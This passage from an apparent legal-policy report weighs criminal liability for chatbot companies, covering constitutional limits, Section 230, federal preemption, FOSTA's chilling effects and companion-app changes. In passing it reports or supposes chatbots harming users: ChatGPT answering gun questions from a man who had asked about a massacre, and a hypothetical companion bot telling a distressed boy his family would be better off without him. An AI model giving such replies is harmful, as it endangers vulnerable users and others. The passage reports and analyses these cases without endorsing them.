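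Limiting an offence to speech aimed at children helps it survive a constitutional challenge, but perhaps less than legislators hope. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It refused to treat violence like sexual material, which states may restrict more tightly for children. A law against chatbots that describe violence to teenagers would therefore be hard to defend, while a law against soliciting a teenager to attack somebody would have a much better chance of being upheld.

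A criminal law is also invalid if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that police and prosecutors can decide for themselves. Courts are especially strict when a vague law might deter lawful speech. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking a magazine of true crime stories. New York's courts had interpreted the law to cover stories of bloodshed and lust "so massed as to become vehicles for inciting violent and depraved crimes". The Court held that nobody could know in advance when a collection of stories reached that point.

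Florida's legislators would face the same difficulty if they punished a chatbot's participation in a crime without defining "participation". "Emotional support", one of Tennessee's eight forbidden training aims, is even vaguer because it could mean anything from counselling to a polite reply.

Requiring knowledge or recklessness makes a vague law fairer, but it does not define the law's terms. A company may know every word its chatbot produces and still not know whether a jury will call those words emotional support. Legislators could reduce the problem by naming the crimes covered and specifying what a user must reveal before a practical answer becomes unlawful. A duty to test chatbots or maintain filters would not avoid the problem, because the law would still have to define which replies they should catch.

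## Federal law that could block a state prosecution

A state chatbot offence could satisfy the First Amendment and still be unenforceable, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). The main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Congress is also considering bills that would override state AI laws, and the Constitution limits one state's power over conduct in another.

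### Why Section 230 matters more to state prosecutors

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* gives the example of a libel posted on Facebook, for which the user is responsible and Meta is not.

The statute, reproduced on GovInfo, exempts every federal criminal law from this rule. It has no general exemption for state crimes and forbids liability under "any State or local law that is inconsistent with this section". *Section 230's Applicability to 'Inconsistent' State Laws* (2017), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that "any" must include criminal law, because if Congress had meant to exempt state crimes, it would have done so as it did for federal ones. Courts have generally agreed.

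Section 230 would therefore not apply to the GUARD Act's offences, but it could apply to New Hampshire's offence and any new one in Florida. In November 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). But murder and manslaughter are usually state crimes, so federal prosecutors could rarely bring the charges that Florida is considering.

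### How Backpage defeated three state laws

Backpage was a classified advertising website that carried many ads for prostitution. In 2012 Washington State made it a felony to knowingly publish an ad for commercial sex that depicted a minor. A publisher could not plead ignorance of the person's age unless it had tried to check an identity document. Tennessee and New Jersey passed similar laws. Backpage sued all three states, and in 2012 and 2013 federal judges stopped them from enforcing the laws.

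The judges concluded that the laws probably conflicted with Section 230 because they punished websites for publishing what users had written. The judge in the Washington case added that making liability depend on what a website knew would give websites a reason not to monitor their content, the problem Congress had tried to solve in 1996.

California used its existing criminal law instead. In October 2016 it charged Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its founders, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with pimping and conspiracy. Prosecutors argued that Backpage had created its own content by copying advertisements onto related websites. A Sacramento judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that a copied advertisement was still the user's work.

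The state filed new charges, and in August 2017 another judge again rejected the pimping counts but let the money-laundering counts proceed. Those counts alleged that the defendants deceived banks and card companies that did not want Backpage's business. Ferrer pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering the next year.

*California v. Ferrer* shows that prosecutors cannot avoid Section 230 by using an old, general statute if the crime consists of publishing someone else's words. But Section 230 would not protect a chatbot company that falsified test results to deceive investigators, no matter who wrote the chatbot's replies, because the falsification would be the company's own conduct.

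Companies do not always win these challenges. In 2025 federal judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to share certain election deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In 2018 Congress made an exception to Section 230 for some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, but it does not cover a shooting or a suicide.

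### Is a chatbot's reply "provided by another"?

Section 230 may not protect OpenAI at all, because ChatGPT's users write only the prompts, whereas Backpage's users wrote the advertisements. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A reply can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them loses the protection even if the user asked for everything in the reply.

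Many courts treat a service as partly responsible for content if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Roommates.com made people state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them with housing. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the website from claims that these questions and matches were discriminatory, but did protect it for what users wrote in an empty comment box. The judges added that an editor who fixes a user's spelling keeps the protection, but one who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting loses it.

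Under this test, a reply generated by the model is probably the company's own content. If a companion chatbot tells a distressed boy that his family would be better off without him, no other person wrote that sentence. The boy's message prompted it, but the part that might be criminal came from the chatbot.

A reply that repeats a web page is easier to defend. If a chatbot searches the web and quotes a forum post word for word, the post's author provided the quoted text, much as a web page's author provides the extract in a search result. The company would probably keep its protection for the quotation, but not for a sentence the chatbot added to recommend the post's advice.

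Summaries are harder to classify. A faithful summary adds little to its source, but one that omits the source's safety warning could resemble the sentence with the missing "not". Courts may also be unsympathetic to companies that repackage other people's information. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that LiveRamp, a data company, was a content provider of the dossiers it offered because it was at least partly responsible for creating them.

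ChatGPT's answers to Phoenix Ikner fall somewhere between an original threat and a quotation. OpenAI says the information was available from public sources, and it could argue that ChatGPT merely "remixed" them. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail when the chatbot has invented a false statement. That argument would not help Florida, because instructions for operating a gun are true and widely published. The state would have to argue that the unlawful part was giving them to someone who had just asked about a massacre. This seems sound, since no gun manual did that, but it depends on the disputed order of Ikner's questions.

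### What judges and the law's authors have said

The most relevant ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, a civil case in a federal court in California. Investors said that fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had tricked them into buying a Chinese penny stock, and that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He wrote that the AI-generated wording would not have existed without "inspiration from the scammers" but was "still the creation of Meta".

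The same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) offers one reading of *Bouck*, that Section 230 does not cover new material from a model but may still cover verbatim copies.

Meta had argued that software, not a person, reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called this response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to delegate the review. If a criminal court took the same view, a chatbot company could not plead ignorance merely because only an automated filter had read a conversation. Goldman objects that Seeborg hardly considered when a machine can be said to know something, an objection that would carry even more weight in a criminal trial.

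*Bouck* is a weak precedent, however. Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that his decision does not bind other courts. He then dismissed the case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really a securities fraud claim, which a federal statute barred the investors from bringing under state law.

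Former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Senator Ron Wyden, also thinks that it does not protect AI output, according to Brown, and Wyden has said much the same. Courts apply the statute's text rather than its drafters' later opinions, but here the text supports their view. During a 2023 hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling.

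Some lawyers disagree. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that the protection covers generative AI platforms, drawing on cases that treated algorithms as neutral channels for other people's material. That comparison fits a search engine better than a chatbot, which normally writes its own output. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, expects courts to extend Section 230 as far as they can (Fortune, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle the issue with a bill to deny AI companies civil and criminal immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

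Recent rulings do not support Walke's prediction. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 early in generative AI cases. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon complain in *section 230*, the blog Techdirt's coverage of the law, that the ruling removes the law's main benefit, the early dismissal of bad cases.

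Prosecutors could also avoid the question of who wrote the reply by charging the company with recklessly releasing a dangerous product. Section 230 applies only when a claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and a Massachusetts court allowed claims about Instagram's addictive design to proceed, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. But if the only danger is what the chatbot writes, a judge might still treat the charge as a publishing claim.

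Section 230 would probably not protect OpenAI for most of what ChatGPT told Ikner. OpenAI would also find it difficult to combine this defence with a First Amendment one, since it would be calling the replies both its own expression and somebody else's information. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. Still, a Florida criminal court would not have to follow Seeborg, and nobody has yet tested the Section 230 argument in a prosecution.

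### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 that aims to replace state AI rules with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and made states with laws on that list ineligible for some federal broadband money.

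A president cannot invalidate state laws alone, though Creative Loafing Tampa Bay describes the order as invalidating certain ones. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and there is little federal law on chatbots.

The order's exception for child safety applies only to the White House's recommendation to Congress, which must not propose overriding lawful state protections for children. The exception does not stop the task force from suing over such a protection, though a suit would be politically awkward. New Hampshire's offence fits the exception, but Uthmeier's proposal also covers crimes by and against adults. In the recommendation, published in March 2026, the White House opposed letting states penalise AI developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, and Uthmeier wants Florida to do something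 very close to that.

The federal government joined a suit against a state AI law for the first time on 24 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The suit was xAI's challenge to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in AI systems. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities but permitted some discrimination in the name of diversity. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). An equal protection argument would be of little use against a law on chatbots that help with shootings.

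Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures is a closer comparison, because a company can break it without knowing what a user has made. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department also filed a statement in xAI's suit against the ban. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. It could make the same arguments against a strict liability offence in Florida. As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have challenged a state's chatbot offence.

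### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could override state laws far more effectively than the president can. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Congress has been reluctant to do so and that a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation failed shortly before Trump signed his order.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Tennessee's abandoned proposal to make training human-like chatbots a felony would have been an obvious target. New Hampshire's offence should survive because it concerns messages to children. Florida's proposal could lose any part that punishes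 companies for how they design or train a model, but would probably keep any part about how they operate a chatbot.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It grew out of the larger draft and would set national rules for advanced AI, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Senate negotiators have worked on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

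| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on general crimes, such as manslaughter | Effect on offences written for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | None, since these laws do not specifically regulate AI | Would block those that regulate development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Apparently still in House committees | Probably none | Would matter mainly for rules on the most advanced models |
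| Senate draft | Apparently not passed by either chamber | Probably none, unless the final text covers any law applied to AI | Could block many of them, depending on its exceptions |

A prosecution of OpenAI under Florida's existing homicide law is therefore less likely to be preempted than one under a new offence, but homicide would be harder to prove.

None of these bills is likely to become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which Democrats will control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects state laws to keep differing but says the new Congress could produce a federal standard. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that overriding state laws would require support from both parties.

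### Punishing conduct in another state

Even if Congress does nothing, a company may object that it built and ran its chatbot outside the prosecuting state. Florida can prosecute an offence committed partly in Florida, and under Florida Statutes section 910.005, a death in the state is enough to give it jurisdiction over a homicide. The two deaths in Tallahassee meet that requirement. If a new offence did not require an injury, the legislature should specify that sending a reply to someone in Florida counts as committing part of the offence there.

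The Constitution also allows this kind of prosecution. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish acts committed elsewhere but "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it". A company accused of recklessness would argue that it intended no such effects, but a court would probably consider its intent to sell its product to Floridians a sufficient connection.

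Florida might find it harder to bring an executive to trial. States must surrender fugitives to one another, but someone who was working in California throughout the alleged crime has not fled from Florida. State laws generally allow, but do not require, a governor to hand over such a person. In 2025 New York's governor refused to extradite a doctor whom Louisiana had charged over abortion pills prescribed to a patient there.

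The Constitution also gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily. In the Backpage cases, the judges thought the states had probably violated this principle by regulating a nationwide website. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that reasoning. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork its residents eat comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

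States still cannot regulate sales made entirely outside their borders. After *Ross*, a federal judge stopped Minnesota from applying a limit on drug price increases to out-of-state sales, according to Justia's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*. Minnesota had tried to control those sales because the drugs later reached its residents.

An offence covering chatbots that take part in crimes in Florida resembles the pork law, because it would punish what a product does inside the state. Tennessee's felony was closer to the drug law, because it would have punished training that mostly happens elsewhere. The legislature could have reduced this problem by copying California and banning the supply in Tennessee of chatbots trained in the forbidden ways.

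Companies could also argue that obeying fifty different chatbot laws is too great a burden. That argument is weaker when they can change a product in just one state. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI altered Grok in Minnesota before the first ruling on the state's ban. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot change it for one state only.

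In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not use punitive damages to change a carmaker's lawful conduct in other states. That was a civil case, but a company convicted in Florida would surely cite it against a fine based on worldwide revenue. Florida could more easily defend a fine based on what the company earned from users in the state.

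## What online services did when a 2018 law exposed them to prosecution

In 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which removed part of Section 230's protection and created a new crime for people who run online services. Several services responded by closing lawful parts of their sites. FOSTA dealt with advertisements for sex, so it is an imperfect guide to chatbots, but it is the closest available test of how services respond to the threat of prosecution.

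### A new crime and an exception to Section 230

Federal law distinguishes prostitution between consenting adults from sex trafficking, which involves children or the use of force, fraud or coercion. Traffickers and independent sex workers advertised on the same websites, especially Backpage, and Section 230 had blocked both victims' lawsuits and state laws against such sites. Congress declared that these websites had been "reckless in allowing the sale of sex trafficking victims".

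Judge Patricia Millett set out FOSTA's provisions in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The most important are:

- a felony, with up to ten years in prison, for anyone who owns, manages or operates an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person"
- an aggravated version, with up to 25 years, for an offender who also promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributes to sex trafficking
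- an exception to Section 230 that lets states prosecute services for conduct that violates the new federal crime or the older ban on sex trafficking, and lets trafficking victims sue

The basic crime requires intent, which is harder to prove than the recklessness that the GUARD Act requires. A general website with some illegal advertisements might therefore have seemed fairly safe from prosecution.

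### Craigslist closes its personal ads

Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, removed all its personal ads two days after Congress passed FOSTA in March 2018, and nearly three weeks before President Trump signed it. The company gave the law as its reason. People had used those ads to look for dates and friends as well as for paid sex. Craigslist later removed its "therapeutic services" section too, and Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, said he lost many of his clients.

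Other services deleted whole sections. One small operator complained that the law made sites liable if they "facilitate" prostitution but did not properly define the word. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sex workers' health and safety, censored some of its own information. The law was meant to protect people from exploitation, but according to Millett, it led another organisation to abandon a tool that sex workers could have used to report violent clients.

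FOSTA did not cause every restriction on sexual material that followed. The Stanford paper *FOSTA, Explicit Content Bans, and Free Speech* describes the closures as part of a longer history that includes pressure from payment companies. The closure of Craigslist's personal ads is the clearest example of the law's effect because of its timing and the company's explanation.

### Few prosecutions under the new crime

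The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's enforcement. Its report *Sex Trafficking* (2021) counted at least eleven federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled platforms in the online sex market. Prosecutors filed six of these after FOSTA became law, but apparently used the new crime in only one, against Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide.

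GAO left out an earlier case, *United States v. Palms*, because prosecutors had charged only the basic version of the crime. The judge acquitted the defendant on that count without sending it to the jury. By March 2021, no court had ordered restitution under the new provision. One person had sued under it for $26 million, and a court had dismissed the case.

Justice Department officials told GAO that the number was low because the law was new and could not apply to earlier conduct, and because prosecutors were already succeeding with racketeering and money-laundering charges. Prosecutors had used those charges, rather than the new crime, against Backpage, the largest site for prostitution ads. Federal authorities seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before Trump signed FOSTA. A jury in Phoenix later convicted three of its former owners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's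 *Backpage Principals Convicted of $500M Prostitution Promotion Scheme*.

Martono pleaded guilty in August 2021, the first person to do so under FOSTA, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2022) reports that he also had to forfeit more than $15 million. He had registered several of his sites' names within days of Backpage's closure. Advertisers could choose from a ready-made list of "intimate activities". He kept the sites running after law enforcement emailed him numerous times to say that traffickers were using them.

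GAO does not appear to have published a later count of prosecutions, so the current number is uncertain. But Martono's case shows that prosecutors can prove recklessness when officials have sent specific warnings to the person in charge.

### Effects on advertising and trafficking

In the best-known study of the closures, Helen Shuxuan Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared cities where people had relied heavily on Backpage and Craigslist's personal ads with cities where people had used them less. If the closures reduced harm, the first group should have improved more. The researchers found no effect on any outcome they measured. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) reports that the number of sex advertisements recovered, but they were spread over more sites, mostly offshore ones that still reached American customers.

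This is good evidence that closing two popular websites did not shrink the market for long. It is weaker evidence about FOSTA itself, because the study measured the closures, and Backpage was closed under older laws. GAO also concluded that the effects of the Backpage closure could not be separated from those of FOSTA's enactment five days later. Comparing cities can also miss a change that affects all of them equally, such as traffickers becoming afraid to advertise anywhere. Some economic research, however, suggests that the law made it harder to sell minors online.

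The market had moved in a similar way in 2010, when Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers went to Backpage. After April 2018, many operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad. In November 2020, GAO could still open 27 sites in this market from an American internet address.

The move made investigations harder. FBI officials told GAO that Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but that foreign sites might not, and that formal requests through other governments could take months or years. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers had fallen significantly since Backpage closed.

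New federal sex-trafficking cases fell from 207 in 2017 to 136 in 2019, according to Law360's *Sex Trafficking Prosecutions Continue To Drop In Fed. Court*. An expert quoted in the article speculated that FOSTA might be responsible, but the decline began in 2015, before the law passed. Fewer prosecutions could reflect less trafficking, worse detection or different priorities, so these figures are weak evidence for or against the law.

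*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a more recent example, the effects of increased legal pressure on sites that share AI-generated sexual images of real people. One large site, MrDeepfakes, shut down, though nobody has confirmed that the law was the reason. CivitAI, a platform for AI image models, tightened its policies before the new rules could be enforced. As with FOSTA, the services that cared about the law changed, and many of their users left. Activity moved to other platforms, with no sign of an overall slowdown.

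### Effects on sex workers' safety

Critics of FOSTA argue that it also endangered sex workers. Online advertising lets them screen clients and work indoors, and Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* says the loss of advertising sites forced some people onto the street.

Street work is more dangerous than indoor work. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) cites a survey in England in which 44% of outdoor workers reported violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor workers. When Rhode Island temporarily decriminalised indoor prostitution, reported rapes fell by about a third between 2004 and 2009.

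Neither finding measures FOSTA's effect. People who work outdoors may differ from those who work indoors in many other ways, and Rhode Island changed the law on prostitution, not on websites. In surveys by sex workers' groups after 2018, respondents reported lost income and more exposure to violence, but the results depend on who chose to answer. It is plausible that FOSTA increased violence, but the evidence on how much is poor.

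### The case for FOSTA

Supporters of FOSTA wanted to hold websites responsible for their part in trafficking. Staca Shehan of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told The Ringer (2018) that survivors should be able to hold "everyone who played a role in their victimization accountable". In a statement quoted by The New Republic, Cy Vance, then Manhattan's district attorney, complained that his office could convict traffickers but "cannot pursue the websites that profited".

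Vance had a point. FOSTA gave state prosecutors like him a power that Section 230 had denied them, though they have made little visible use of it.

The anti-trafficking paper *The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022) argues that closing more sites would greatly disrupt traffickers. It attributes the survival of such sites partly to foreign operations and to the businesses that host them and process their payments. On this view, the government should enforce the law more vigorously. Gretta Goodwin, who directed GAO's review, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be "premature" to call the law useless after three years.

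These are reasonable arguments for keeping the power to prosecute people like Martono, but less persuasive as a defence of FOSTA's wording, which frightened services that were nothing like his. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law's practical consequences far exceeded its legal ones, and the enforcement record supports this.

### A narrow reading, five years later

Koszyk, the Woodhull foundation and three others challenged FOSTA under the First Amendment. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the challenge proceed and acknowledged that "facilitate" could mean either making prostitution easier in any way or, in its narrower criminal-law sense, aiding and abetting it.

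In July 2023 the court chose the second meaning and upheld the law. Millett relied heavily on *United States v. Hansen*, which the Supreme Court had decided two weeks earlier. Under her reading, the law covers only people who intend to aid or abet somebody's prostitution, so it does not criminalize general advocacy, safety advice for sex workers or archives of old web pages.

EFF, which helped represent the challengers, called the narrower reading a significant improvement but said it left online services with many unanswered questions. In *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It*, Goldman (2023) still considered FOSTA a bad law.

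The decision came more than five years after Craigslist closed its personal ads, and the company does not appear to have restored them. A court can uphold a vague law against a First Amendment challenge, but services may have permanently removed lawful speech by then.

### What carries over to chatbots

Craigslist could not easily tell a genuine personal ad from a disguised offer of paid sex. Advertisers used coded language, so even a moderator who read an ad carefully might have been unsure. The company could remove its whole personals section without much harm to the rest of its business.

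A chatbot operator could face the same calculation. Suppose a feature earns $1 million a year, and the company's lawyers estimate a 1% annual chance of a prosecution that would cost $200 million in legal fees, penalties and lost business. The expected cost is $2 million a year, so the company would drop the feature even if almost everyone used it lawfully and a jury would probably acquit. The company would not count the benefit to users beyond what they pay.

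The response to FOSTA also suggests that requiring a guilty mind is not enough to keep services from withdrawing. FOSTA's basic crime required intent, but services withdrew because they did not know what "facilitate" meant. Some news reports use the same word for Florida's proposed offence. Florida's courts might eventually follow Millett and require an intent to help, but companies could spend years guessing what the law means before then. This is another reason for legislators to define precisely which replies are unlawful.

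A website's owner can go to prison for 25 years under FOSTA, whereas the penalties for chatbot companies in New Hampshire's law and the GUARD Act are mainly modest fines. Companies have less reason to panic over these penalties, though the suspension of business that Uthmeier proposes might change that.

The most important difference is that chatbot companies have more control over what their services say. Craigslist's users wrote the ads, so the company could only screen, delete or refuse them. A chatbot's operator can change its instructions, add filters and often choose another model, and a developer can retrain the model. Both can test the result on thousands of simulated conversations before any customer sees it. A company that fears prosecution over replies urging children to hurt themselves can therefore make those replies much rarer without closing the service, which makes criminal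 liability fairer for chatbot companies than for websites.

But an operator can control a chatbot's replies without knowing why a user is asking. It can train the chatbot never to recommend suicide, because that reply is dangerous whoever receives it. Explaining how a gun's safety catch works is harmless for most users but disastrous for a few, so an operator that risked prosecution over those few might stop answering the question for everyone. FOSTA is therefore a better guide to the effects of an offence like Florida's, which covers taking part in crimes, than to the effects of one that prohibits specific messages to children.

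Users who want a companion chatbot without safeguards could also move to one beyond the reach of American prosecutors, by choosing a foreign service or downloading a model. This might be easier for them than moving was for advertisers, because a companion chatbot, unlike a classified site, is useful even if no one else in the same city uses it. Many people would probably stay with the large companies for their better models, but those who left might include the people at greatest risk.

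If users moved to foreign chatbots or to models on their own computers, investigators could lose evidence, as the FBI did when Backpage closed. OpenAI says it gave the police account information after the FSU shooting. An anonymous foreign operator might keep no logs, and a model running on the user's own computer would have no operator to ask.

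## Whether criminal liability would make human-like chatbots less common

After FOSTA, several online services removed lawful features because they feared prosecution. Chatbot companies could react similarly by making their products less human-like or by restricting who can use them. There are no known prosecutions yet, so the best evidence is how these companies have responded to lawsuits, regulators and civil laws.

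### How many people use chatbots for company

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 13% used one daily.

The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). It counted teenagers who used ChatGPT as a companion and those who tried Character AI once out of curiosity.

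The figures are lower when surveys ask narrower questions. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey from autumn 2025, found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation. In the same survey, 12% had used them for emotional support or advice, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026).

The newest survey, by Common Sense Media (2026), also covers younger children. Of its 1,204 respondents aged 9 to 17, 86% used AI. More than a third of those users, or roughly 30% of all respondents, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. This doesn't prove that such use has grown since Pew's survey, because the ages and questions were different.

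OpenAI and Anthropic have studied conversations instead of surveying people. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. Anthropic's 2025 study of its chatbot, Claude, found that 2.9% of conversations involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship, while companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

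These results can all be right. A girl might send ChatGPT 500 messages in a month, ten of them about a friend who is ignoring her. A survey could count her as someone who uses AI for emotional support, but only 2% of her messages would fall into that category. The company studies also left out companion apps, and OpenAI's excluded users who had said they were under eighteen.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's use involves many messages and people. Users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 1.9% was nearly 50 million a day. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

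People use companion apps far more intensively than general assistants. Character Technologies reported in a court filing that it had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). An offence limited to such apps would affect the heaviest users but miss the many teenagers who confide in a general assistant.

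### What companies changed under pressure from lawsuits and regulators

Replika, a companion app, lets each user build a lasting friend or partner. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited the danger to children and emotionally fragile people, and the app's lack of age checks. Within days, users far beyond Italy complained that their companions were refusing sexual conversations. The timing suggests the order contributed to the change but doesn't prove it.

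In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in a Replika forum before and after the change. Posts became more negative and mentioned mental health more often. People who post in a forum are probably more attached than the average user, so the study shows that some users suffered, but not how many. In March 2023 Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

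Character AI went further, but only for minors. In late October 2025 it announced that users under eighteen would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November. The company was facing several lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's, as well as questions from regulators, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. The suits were largely about harmful conversations, and the company removed the feature that allowed them rather than just adding filters.

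The effect on children is hard to measure. News reports in 2025 put Character AI's monthly users at about 20 million, while the court filing put them at 12 million. Rijo notes that the filing does not specify whether the company measured the lower figure before or after the change. Rijo's later article, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026), reports that 2.1 million American accounts had declared an age under eighteen. Nobody appears to have published data on how many of those children stopped using companions, went to another app, or lied about their age.

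Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the app will close if no suitable buyer appears. Legal trouble was only part of the problem. According to Rijo, the company earned $5.3 million in revenue in August 2026 but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs. Lawsuits and regulators had also scared off investors. Civil pressure may therefore help close the best-known companion app without any prosecution, although Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories.

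OpenAI has mostly separated children from adults. In September 2025, three weeks after the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, it announced software that would estimate whether a ChatGPT user was a minor. It began rolling the software out to most users in January 2026. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), users whom OpenAI identifies as probably under eighteen may get a version designed to reduce exposure to romantic role-play, graphic content and depictions of self-harm.

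Changes in ChatGPT's warmth have followed its customers' wishes more closely than the law. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more reserved GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 friendlier. In October it retrained GPT-5 to discourage emotional reliance, but the next version it released, a few weeks later, was warmer again. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Several lawsuits had by then blamed the model for deaths, but OpenAI said it removed the model because few people still chose it.

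Legal pressure has therefore made chatbots less human-like mainly for children. Age checks may even make companies more willing to offer human-like chatbots to adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would act like a friend if a user wanted it to, and that age checks would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI later postponed the erotica.

### What the state companion laws require

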